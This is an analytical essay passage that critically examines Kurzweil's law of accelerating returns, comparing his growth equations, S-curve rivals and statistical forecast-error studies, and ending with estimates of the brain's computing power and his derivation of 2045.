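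Kurzweil considers and rejects this form in the appendix. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thinks the trends to date fit a double exponential. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes a discussion with Moravec and Vinge in which Kurzweil also said he saw no good theoretical grounds for an exponent above 1.

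The argument from finite matter is weak by itself. A double exponential also outgrows any fixed stock of matter and energy, only somewhat later. A formula that ends in an infinity may still describe growth well for a long time before it fails. Sandberg compares such formulas to Newton's theory of gravity, which contains infinities and is still extremely useful.

A better reason to doubt a literal infinity is that improvement comes in generations, because someone has to finish one machine before it can help to build the next, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If each generation adds *W*² to knowledge *W*, then knowledge starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is double exponential, whereas continuous improvement at a rate of *W*² reaches infinity in a finite time. For improvement in generations to do the same, infinitely many generations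 would have to fit into a finite time, so the length of a generation would have to shrink quickly towards zero. New generations of chips were about two years apart when Kurzweil restated his law in Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), so his finite curve is easier to defend than the argument he gave for it.

Kurzweil's law describes exponential growth, which is easy to mistake for hyperbolic growth, the kind that reaches infinity by a finite date. The historian Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that exponential growth can't last in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning, taken literally, soon becomes absurd. Bess describes a process that doubles in fourteen years, again in seven, "and so on". If every step took half as long as the last, growth would be hyperbolic and would reach infinity within 28 years, which would be absurd. But suppose the rate of progress doubles every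 decade, as Kurzweil holds, and that the whole twentieth century was worth twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. Successive blocks of progress of that size then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and the sum of such a series has no upper limit, so infinitely many blocks can't fit into a finite time. This doesn't address Bess's practical worry about whether growth can last.

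### The last step in the appendix

Kurzweil has a second route to the double exponential, through networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, valued a network of *n* users at *n*². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because the Internet does not become twice as valuable to each user when it doubles in size. He puts the value to each user at log *n*, so the whole network is worth *n* log *n*. By analogy he adds a term to the growth of knowledge:

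d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

Kurzweil gives the solution as *W* = exp(exp(*t*)), which is wrong. The derivative of that function is exp(*t*) × exp(exp(*t*)), or *W* ln *W*, but his equation has an additional *W* term. Substituting *u* = ln *W* into the equation as printed gives d*u*/d*t* = 1 + *u*. If *W* starts at 1, then *u* = exp(*t*) − 1, so the correct solution is *W* = exp(exp(*t*) − 1), which Moravec had published two years before the book came out. The error is harmless because the two formulas differ only by a constant factor of about 2.7.

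Much more depends on the choice of the logarithm. Moravec found that merely squaring it brings the infinity back:

| d*W*/d*t* | *W*, starting from 1 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | exp(*t*) | never |
| exp(*t*) × *W* | exp(exp(*t*) − 1) | never |
| *W* + *W* ln *W* | exp(exp(*t*) − 1) | never |
| *W* + *W* (ln *W*)² | exp(tan *t*) | *t* = π/2 |
| *W*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | *t* = 1 |

So the difference between a finite and an infinite future depends on a term that Kurzweil borrowed from a formula for the value of networks, and nobody has measured whether knowledge about computers grows that way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* offers a more direct argument for the term, which is that each researcher might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers because ideas spread weakly between them. But it also says that only a narrow range of equations behaves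 like this, at least when improvement is continuous.

### Is computing power proportional to knowledge?

Kurzweil calls *V* = *c*₁*W* a conservative assumption because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit doubles speed and a better processor layout doubles it again, the gain is fourfold. Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) starts from *V* = exp(*W*), in which each added piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. Under this assumption, people who add to knowledge at a steady pace, without help from computers, produce exponential growth, as in Moore's law. Past exponential growth in computing power alone is therefore not evidence that computers speed up their own improvement.

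If computers do produce the knowledge, Moravec's version reaches infinity at a finite date. He decided that it was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge takes more computing. Using *V* = *W* instead gives exponential growth, which stays finite at every date, so calling it conservative rather understates the difference.

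It is also hard to say what would count as evidence here, because *W* has no unit, and the choice of unit can change the apparent rate of progress. In chess, for example, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that the computing power used grew by 38% a year on average. A chart from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, shows the ratings of chess programs rising in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years. Because ratings are a logarithmic scale, the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If knowledge were defined as whatever is proportional to the computing power it makes possible, Kurzweil's first assumption would be true by definition, and only his second could be false.

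### Does faster computing produce knowledge in proportion?

In the full model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to *N*, so doubling the resources should double the growth rate. Kurzweil's figures conflict with this. The growth rate tripled between about 1930 and 2001, so *N* should have tripled too. His appendix puts the resources available for computing at about a trillion dollars a year. The model therefore implies spending of over $300 billion a year in about 1930, when the industry made tabulating machines and desk calculators. Spending must have risen far more than threefold, and each dollar must have contributed much less to the growth rate as spending rose.

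Research on chips shows the same thing more directly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If growth were proportional to effort, that increase would have cut a two-year doubling time to about six weeks, but it stayed at about two years. This isn't an exact test of Kurzweil's equation, because it measures researchers rather than spending on computers, and density rather than price-performance. But a discrepancy that large is hard to explain by the choice of measures.

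Counting publications gives a similar result. Gray estimated in 1999 that the scientific literature on computing was growing by about 15% a year, doubling every five years, while price-performance doubled every year. Papers are a crude measure of knowledge, and important findings may grow more slowly. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of total investment. Exponentially growing investment would then produce first-rate findings at a constant rate. Together with Moravec's multiplying innovations, this gives steady exponential growth in computing power without either of the proportionalities that Kurzweil assumes.

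Whether his double exponential survives such falling returns depends on their kind. Extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, so that doubling *N* less than doubles progress. Economists model this by raising *N* to a power λ below 1. If *N* grows exponentially, so does *N* raised to λ, and the double exponential survives with a slower acceleration. But ideas may also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. The economist Charles Jones models this by replacing *W* on the right-hand side with *W* raised to the power 1 − β, where β is above zero. If resources grow exponentially at the rate *c*₄, knowledge then settles into plain exponential growth at the rate λ*c*₄/β. Any positive β eventually removes the second level of growth, although this can take a long time if β is small.

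Bloom and colleagues' evidence points towards Jones's account. In the 2017 version of their paper, they attribute exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset its falling productivity. The upward bend in the early record does not refute this, since a new paradigm may make discoveries easier for a while. A forecaster therefore can't assume the bend will continue just because spending does.

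### Can resources grow exponentially without end?

Kurzweil addresses the usual objection that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He argues that the resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded". One is the growing order of the process itself, which provides better tools at every stage. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, including changing markets, which keeps supplying new options. He accepts that matter and energy set limits, but does not expect them to constrain growth until after this century.

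The *N* in his equations is expenditure, not tools or options, and money may be scarce even when those are plentiful. The number of chip researchers has risen eighteenfold since the early 1970s, or roughly 6% a year, about twice as fast as the world economy. That can go on for decades because chip research is a small part of the economy, but not indefinitely. Even an economy that spreads into space must eventually slow down. Sandberg notes that the volume within reach after a time *t* grows at most as *t*³, because nothing travels faster than light.

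In Kurzweil's equations, if spending (*N*) stopped rising, d*W*/d*t* would become a constant times *W*. Knowledge (*W*) would still grow exponentially, with its doubling time fixed at the last value it reached. A halt in spending growth would be much more serious in Jones's version, where exponential growth depends on an exponential rise in effort. Without that rise, knowledge would grow only as a power of time, and its doubling time would keep lengthening.

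The equations also omit part of the law as Kurzweil states it in words. He writes in the essay that computing attracts resources because it has become more effective, but in the appendix those resources (*N*) grow at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge (*W*). Sandberg questions this, since knowledge should enrich the economy that pays for computing. He argues that any positive feedback from *W* to *N* would produce an infinity at a finite date.

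"Any" is slightly too strong. Kurzweil's solution is the same as if each doubling of price-performance added a fixed sum to annual spending, and that feedback is weak enough to keep everything finite. If each doubling adds a fixed percentage instead, Sandberg is right. Suppose price-performance starts out doubling every year and each doubling raises spending by about 7%. Then d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *W* to the power 1.1, and the model reaches infinity in just over fourteen years, which would have been 2015 if it started in 2001. That did not happen, so something must have offset the feedback, and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas is an obvious candidate. A model with both forces could accelerate, hold steady or slow down, depending on which is stronger, but the law as Kurzweil words it includes only the feedback.

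### Is technology an evolutionary process?

Kurzweil bases his case for continuing the curve beyond any particular machine on a claim about evolution in general. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book, defines the law as the inherent acceleration of the rate of evolution, with technology continuing the process that biology began. In his essay, he writes that the first cells took billions of years, the major animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. He writes that fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and that by 2001 a paradigm shift took only a few years.

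Kurzweil's timetable follows only the line of descent that leads to people who build computers. Bacteria have evolved for just as long without a comparable speeding up, so evolution doesn't produce acceleration everywhere. Sandberg points out that recent events are also better recorded and seem more important, which makes any list of milestones bunch towards the present. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such predictions, argues that Kurzweil's law began as a reflection on computer hardware and ended as a claim about a purpose built into the universe. Kurzweil has called the Singularity our "destiny", but a belief about destiny doesn't give forecasters the growth rate they need.

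Technology clearly does evolve in a more modest sense. Engineers inherit earlier designs, vary them and keep what works, and unlike natural selection they can do so with a goal in mind. This process produces feedback, but the feedback may be weak. If d*W*/d*t* is proportional to the square root of *W*, each advance still builds on everything before it, yet knowledge grows only as the square of time. To get exponential or double-exponential growth, Kurzweil needs the particular proportionalities in his equations, and these don't follow from any general fact about evolution.

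The claim that a new paradigm takes over when the old one reaches its limit has better support, including some from outside computing. *Big and Small* (2010) reports that each particle accelerator technology after 1930 increased energy exponentially up to a ceiling, and then a new technology replaced it. Together they raised the energy by a factor of 10¹⁰ in sixty years, doubling it about every 22 months, which is as fast as Moore's law. But the Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, is still the most powerful accelerator, so a long series of successful replacements did not ensure that the next one would come on time.

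The record for small arms is even longer. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, compared more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles, and found that they had improved faster than exponentially since about 1200. The team tried five curves, including Kurzweil's double exponential. It fitted better than a plain exponential, but a simpler curve whose growth rate rises linearly fitted slightly better still. Kurzweil had printed that kind of curve by mistake in 2001. Two plain exponentials, with the growth rate changing in 1832, fitted best but did worse in tests of how well each curve would have predicted later weapons.

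Some of this regularity comes from the method. Kott and colleagues had no agreed measure of how good a weapon is, so they combined muzzle velocity, range, projectile mass and rate of fire, and chose the weights that made the combination follow each curve most closely. Muzzle energy alone followed no regular trend. Even with eight centuries of data and a measure weighted to fit the curves, they could not clearly distinguish a law of continuous acceleration from a single industrial revolution. Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines covers only one century.

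## Extrapolating technology curves

A curve that fits past data can still give wrong predictions. *Making AI Inevitable* recounts how the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the steady doubling of coal extraction in 1904. He later extended the law to human thought, and by 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output stopped following the curve after the First World War, and the infinite progress he predicted had not happened by the end of 2025.

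Extrapolating backwards has similar problems. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, plotted the amount of functional DNA in major groups of organisms against the time when each group arose. On a logarithmic chart the points lie close to a straight line, with a doubling every 376 million years. The line reaches a single DNA letter 9.7 billion years ago, about five billion years before the Earth formed. Sharov and Gordon concluded that life came here from elsewhere. It seems at least as likely that early evolution ran at a different pace. Their margin of error, 2.5 billion years either way, rests on the doubtful assumption that growth was roughly exponential all along.

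The quantity a curve tracks may also differ from the one that matters. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from brain to computer, and by 2006 they could send 40. Nordmann (2008) describes in *Singular Simplicity* how enthusiasts extrapolated this increase to predict communication as fast as speech by 2020. They left out the intense concentration users needed to send each bit. No interface had matched speech by 2020.

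A past trend supports a forecast only if whatever drove the trend will continue, and a good fit to past data is weak evidence that it will. The evidence is stronger if the same method correctly predicts later data from earlier data. Few people who extrapolate to a singularity have run this test, but economists and physicists have run it for dozens of other technologies.

### The early part of an S-curve

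The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the first half of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic formula

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + exp(−α(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint the exponential term in the denominator is huge, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula reduces to *M* exp(α(*t* − *t*₀)), a plain exponential.

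The table compares the two for a quantity that starts out doubling every two years.

| Years from midpoint | S-curve, % of ceiling | Exponential, % of ceiling | Exponential too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| −10 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3% |
| −6 | 11 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| −2 | 33 | 50 | 50% |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| +4 | 80 | 400 | 400% |
| +10 | 97 | 3,200 | 3,200% |

The quantity grows about thirtyfold between the first row and the second, yet the curves never differ by more than about 3%, a difference that ordinary noise in price data would hide. Someone with only those ten years of data could not tell whether the ceiling was thirty times the latest figure or thirty thousand times.

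Modis still tries to estimate a ceiling from the data. Kurzweil wrote that many trends were approaching the "knee of the curve", where "events erupt at an increasingly furious pace" (quoted in TechTalks, *Is it time to retire futurism?*, 2022). The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential has no knee. Modis agrees, but allows that the word could mean the time when a process that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously. In his examples (American oil, world population and transistor counts), that happened at 7–13% of the ceiling. He concludes that a trend at its knee can grow only another 7- to 14-fold, far too little for a singularity.

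Hofstadter's point about the knee is correct, but it barely weakens the forecast, because Kurzweil bases his date on a threshold, not on the knee. Modis's estimate is much weaker, because it assumes that nothing can matter much to society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. Computing is a counterexample. Computers had changed banking, science and warfare by the 1970s, and their price-performance has since risen by far more than a factor of 14.

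### Do successive S-curves add up to an exponential?

Kurzweil answers Modis by pointing to a succession of paradigms, in which a new S-curve takes over whenever an old one flattens. *The real cost of sequencing* similarly describes both Moore's law and the roughly yearly doubling of hard-drive storage density as many overlapping S-curves, each from a separate innovation.

Burg and Ausubel tested this within a single paradigm in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021). They took the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel made in each year from 1959 to 2013 and measured its transistors per square millimetre. Counting transistors per chip would have overstated miniaturisation, because chip area doubled every 8.3 years. They found six waves of growth, in which density typically rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

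A tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling about every 33 months, the same rate Burg and Ausubel got by fitting a plain exponential to the data from 1973 on. So the waves add up to something like Moore's law, as Kurzweil says. But they also make it risky to judge the trend from a few years of data. The steep years alone would give a doubling every 22 months, while the flat years alone might suggest that Moore's law had ended.

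Modis replies that chains of S-curves are fractal, with the small curves fitting inside a larger one that eventually levels off too. Kurzweil concedes that the larger curve will level off, but only after the Singularity, when it would no longer affect his forecast. They therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is, and the early part of a curve gives almost no information about that.

Chips have exceeded the ceilings people have estimated from chip data. In 2012 Modis predicted that transistor counts would grow by at most another factor of eight. Nvidia's largest graphics chip held about 7 billion transistors that year, and its H100 held 80 billion ten years later. When Burg and Ausubel fitted their data with just two large S-curves, the second levelled off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre, but the H100 has nearly 100 million. American oil production, another of Modis's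 examples, seemed to follow its S-curve for decades until fracking lifted annual output above the 1970 peak in 2018. These cases don't rule out a ceiling, but they show that an S-curve needs as much justification as an exponential, because it adds a claim about where growth will stop.

### An S-curve forecast for AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the same idea to AI and concluded that no singularity was in sight. Their main data are yearly totals of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They modelled the total as a sum of logistic curves,

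*L*(*t*) = *a*₀ + Σ *a*ᵢ / (1 + exp(−(*t* − *m*ᵢ)/*w*ᵢ))

in which each wave *i* has its own ceiling *a*ᵢ, midpoint *m*ᵢ and width *w*ᵢ. A standard algorithm adjusted these numbers until the squared errors were as small as possible. The best fit had three waves.

| Wave | Systems it adds in all | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third (deep learning) | 1,665 | 2024 |

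Jin and colleagues consider a wave finished two standard deviations after its midpoint, which puts the end of the deep learning wave in 2040. From yearly totals of AI papers, they get a midpoint at the end of 2024 and an end in 2036. They therefore expect the current wave to fade between about 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental theoretical breakthrough.

The sum of three waves fits extremely closely, explaining 99.96% of the variation, compared with 94.5% for a single exponential. But it has ten adjustable parameters, and running totals are smooth to begin with. The second-best fit was a formula best known from the study of financial bubbles, in which growth keeps accelerating, with oscillations, towards a critical date. It explained 99.95%, and the two were practically tied (168.6 against 168.9) on a measure that penalises extra parameters. So a curve that levels off and one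 that accelerates towards a critical date fit the same data about equally well.

The table is also rather good evidence for Kurzweil. The second wave was four times as large as the first, and the third was 26 times as large as the second. If that pattern continued, a fourth wave would be far larger than the first three combined. Jin and colleagues expect new waves in the long run, so their forecast of a slowdown depends on the next one arriving late. The formula has no term for when a new wave begins.

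Events since 2024 do not yet test the count. With these parameters, the third wave adds 96 systems a year at its peak and 89 a year at the end of 2026, a fall too small to notice. By 2030 the figure should be about 65, and a continued rise would then refute the model. AI has since helped solve long-standing mathematical problems, as Clark pointed out in October 2026, and there is no sign that its abilities grew fastest in 2024. This does not test the model either, because a system that can prove theorems and one that can sort photographs each add one to the total.

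### Tuomi's attack on the chip record

In 2002 the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged the historical record that the arguments so far take for granted, arguing that the common versions of Moore's law had not held. Moore's original statement concerned the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Tuomi argued that people had stretched it into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social change, which he thought the evidence did not support. He also argued that the chip industry had developed under unusual economic conditions, with ordinary demand playing a limited part, so its past was a poor guide to its future. Kurzweil published a reply the following year.

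Tuomi has the stronger case on the doubling time, because the popular figure of 18 months doesn't describe the whole record. Burg and Ausubel found that transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, while transistor density doubled every 17 months and later every 33. A thousandfold gain takes 14 years if doubling takes 17 months and more than 27 years if it takes 33, so a forecaster who uses the wrong doubling time can be off by more than a decade.

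Kurzweil replied to Tuomi's objection, correctly, that a slower exponential is still an exponential. The objection doesn't disprove fifty years of exponential growth, but it does affect any predicted date for the singularity, because that date depends on how fast the growth is.

Kurzweil also answered that his law concerns the price-performance of computing, which depends on density, speed and design, so a discrepancy in transistor counts does not refute it. This is a fair defence, but it makes the law harder to check, because measuring performance requires comparing machines that did different jobs, which is harder than counting transistors.

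A longer record can't settle the point about economic conditions. Even if Tuomi was wrong about every doubling time, the industry's growth might still have depended on circumstances that will not last.

### Milestones on a log-log chart

Kurzweil supports his forecast with a second kind of chart, which covers milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time until the next milestone against the number of years before the present, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the gaps between milestones appear to be about to vanish.

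Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* who has discussed the singularity on his blog, The Technium, objects that such a chart always puts the singularity at the moment someone draws the chart. Suppose, for example, that milestones occurred a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2000. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and they form a straight line that ends in 2000. Someone drawing the chart in 1100 would know only the first four milestones, which would then be 999,100, 99,100, 9,100 and 100 years in the past. The gaps would still be 900,000, 90,000 and 9,000 years, so the line would be almost as straight, but it would end in 1100.

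Kelly is right that the chart's old milestones can't date a singularity, because moving the end point by a few decades makes no visible difference to how long ago the first cells appeared. Only the last few points could date it, and their importance is the hardest to judge. But Kurzweil bases his 2045 date on trends in computing, not on this chart, so he loses only the chart's support for his claim that all of evolution accelerates together.

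Critics have also accused Kurzweil of picking milestones that fit his trend. He responded by plotting lists from fifteen different sources, which showed much the same trend. This rules out the suspicion that he alone arranged the data, but it does less to address the bias towards recent events, which all the list-makers may share.

People can agree on the milestones and still disagree about the future. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis combined thirteen lists, one of them his own, into a set of "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil has also charted. Kurzweil sees runaway growth in them, while Modis sees an S-curve that passed its midpoint around 1990.

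Modis repeated the exercise with 27 milestones in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). He assumed that the complexity a milestone adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one, then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the totals. On the logistic curve, complexity had reached 50.1% of its ceiling by 1990. Jin and colleagues, with data to 2023, found a midpoint in 2024. Midpoints so close to the end of the data are somewhat suspect, because an S-curve fitted to a series that has only ever accelerated can hardly turn before the data stop. The method therefore tends to place the point where growth is fastest near the present, much as the log-log chart does with the singularity.

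The exponential reading of the milestones has been tested and has failed. In 2012 Modis calculated that continued exponential growth would bring more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Even with AI, 2025 did not match a century that included antibiotics, nuclear weapons, the structure of DNA and the computer. The S-curve reading also looks doubtful, because it implies that the pace of change has been falling since about 1990, which is hard to reconcile with AI in 2026.

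### How large have forecast errors been?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested extrapolation on historical data. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every year in each series, they fitted a formula to only the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and measured the errors.

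The two most relevant formulas are a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed the latter for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is cumulative production. If *w* is 1, doubling *x* halves the cost.

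Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A more complex formula that used both time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Other curves with many adjustable parameters may have the same problem, including the model of AI waves, which has ten.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. For household solar electricity, with data up to 2009, the expected error was a factor of two either way for 2020 and about five for 2030. Computers improved faster than most of the other technologies, but their forecast errors followed the same pattern.

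Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went on to derive how large the errors should be. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If *K* is the typical size of the shocks and a forecaster estimates μ from *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is roughly

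*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which causes a forecast error proportional to the horizon τ, so its square grows as τ². A longer data record shrinks the second term but not the first.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but they were larger than predicted because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for this persistence and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well.

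The price of a transistor is the closest measure of the cost of computing in the data. Over 38 years its logarithm fell by 0.50 a year, which means the price halved every 17 months, and *K* was 0.24. These values give the following forecast for 20 years ahead.

1. The central forecast is a fall of 20 × 0.50 = 10 in the logarithm, so transistors become about 22,000 times cheaper.
2. With *m* = 37, the bracket is 20 + 400/37 = 30.8. Persistence raises it by a factor of about 1.85, to 57.
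3. The standard error is the square root of 0.24² × 57, or 1.81. Two standard errors are 3.62, which is a factor of 37.
4. The 95% band therefore runs from about 600 times cheaper to about 820,000 times cheaper.

The forecast band gives a range of dates for any given gain in computing. The central forecast reaches the 22,000-fold gain after 20 years, the optimistic edge after 14 years and the pessimistic edge after almost 30. Estimates of the computing required to match the brain differ by orders of magnitude, but even if the requirement were known exactly, a careful extrapolation of the hardware trend would give a window of about 15 years.

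This is probably the favourable case. Farmer and Lafond found that the size of a technology's shocks rises nearly in proportion to its rate of improvement, but transistors were unusually steady for how fast they improved. With shocks of the size typical for such a fast trend, the factor of 37 would be over 400. There was also some sign that progress fell short of forecasts made more than about eleven years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also selected their sample with hindsight, leaving out 13 of the original 66 technologies because these had shown no significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, but someone forecasting its price in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out.

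The results still favour extrapolation over the view that technology is unpredictable. On these figures, the chance that transistors would not get cheaper in 20 years was negligible. Farmer and Lafond also mention that expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A simple trend line with a realistic error band would have been a useful check on those forecasts.

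### Does progress follow the calendar or effort?

Moore's law ties progress to time and Wright's law ties it to production, yet they forecast almost equally well. Nagy and colleagues confirmed an explanation that Devendra Sahal had proposed in 1979: if cost falls as exp(−*at*) while cumulative production grows as exp(*gt*), then cost is also proportional to production raised to the power −*a*/*g*, so both laws fit the same history. Production grew roughly exponentially in nearly all of their 62 cases, so the data could not distinguish between the laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts also tend to err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

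Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate. Suppose that cumulative chip production has been doubling every two years and that cost has been halving every two years, so *w* is 1. Moore's law then gives a 1,024-fold fall in cost after 20 years, whatever happens to production. Under Wright's law, the time needed for the same fall depends on future annual production.

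| Annual production from now on | Years until cost has fallen 1,024-fold |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 11 |
| Doubles every two years, as before | 20 |
| Doubles every four years | 36 |
| Stays constant | about 3,000 |

If Wright's law is the better guide, a forecast based only on time will give too early a date when production growth slows and too late a date when it speeds up. The last row is an extreme case, and laboratories could keep improving chips even if annual production stopped growing. But research also takes effort, and the eighteenfold rise in chip researchers since the early 1970s suggests that effort rose steeply while the trend over time looked smooth.

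However, the evidence doesn't establish that greater production causes the cost declines Wright's law describes. Falling costs also raise production, because people buy more chips when they are cheaper, so a firm that doubled its output might reduce its costs by less than the formula implies. Distinguishing Wright's law from Moore's law would require data on technologies whose production stalled or suddenly surged, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of those. For chips, the current surge in demand from AI may eventually provide such a test, because costs should now fall faster than the old trend under Wright's law but not under Moore's law.

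## From a computing curve to a date

To turn a curve of computing power into a date, most forecasters have based their threshold on the human brain, the only example of general intelligence they have. But the brain's computing speed has to be estimated, and the best-known estimates differ by a factor of up to a million.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec began with the retina, which he understood well from years of programming robots to see. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. He treated each one as signalling an edge or a movement at one point in the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer would need 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ operations per second to match the retina.

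Moravec then had to scale up from the retina to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons but 100,000 times the volume. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he used a compromise factor of 10,000, which gives 10¹³ operations per second. Ten years later he scaled by volume alone and got 10¹⁴.

This method counts the useful work that a piece of tissue does and ignores activity that a computer wouldn't need to copy. Its weak point is assuming that the rest of the brain works at the same rate as the retina. Moravec could not check this for the parts that reason and plan, because nobody had a program that did the same job.

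Kurzweil counted connections between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he estimates what it would take to simulate every neuron and connection in detail:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

He uses 10¹⁶ for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does without copying its neurons. The first three factors also come to 10¹⁶, so his two figures differ only in whether a signal crossing a connection counts as one calculation or a thousand.

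Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, wrote that different estimates consistently point to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶. The estimates he listed were based on counts of neurons and synapses, extrapolations from simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparisons of speech recognition programs with the auditory cortex. Published estimates vary more than he suggested, since both of Moravec's figures are below that range and Kurzweil's figure for a detailed simulation is a thousand times the top of it.

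The computation that AI models use can also be compared with estimates for the brain. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra put a ten-year-old's brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a leading AI model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). At 50 tokens a second, the model would use 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close to Moravec's first estimate. This suggests that a good deal of intellectual work takes much less than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The comparison can't show which estimate of the brain is right, because these models are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

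### Kurzweil's route to 2045

To estimate when the singularity will happen, Kurzweil compares the capacity of computers with that of all human brains combined. He rounds the population up to ten billion and assigns each brain 10¹⁶ calculations per second, for a total of 10²⁶. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the argument from his book.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
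2. By then the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, or 10⁹ times $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers therefore perform at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new computers perform 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.
5. Kurzweil considers the change in the early 2030s too small to be a singularity and the change in the mid-2040s large enough.

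The appendix to the same book gives a slightly different answer. There Kurzweil fits a curve to twentieth-century machines, with *S* for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2023 and all of humanity's in 2049, four years after 2045, the date he made famous. The growth rates differ more than the dates. The curve reaches 10¹⁷ in 2026 and then doubles about every nine months on average until it reaches 10²⁶. If the chapter's "early 2030s" means 2032, computing has to double about every five months to cover the same range by 2045.

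AI Impacts mainly objects that the billionfold threshold looks arbitrary. It is unclear why production equal to every human brain on Earth would not profoundly disrupt society, but a billion times as much would. The date depends heavily on this choice. By the appendix formula, with spending at $10¹² a year, annual production equals all human brains in 2026, a thousand times as much in 2034, a million times in 2042 and a billion times in 2049. Someone who accepted Kurzweil's curve and his estimate of the brain could still defend any of these years. AI Impacts allows that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened, but that is a weaker claim than a forecast.

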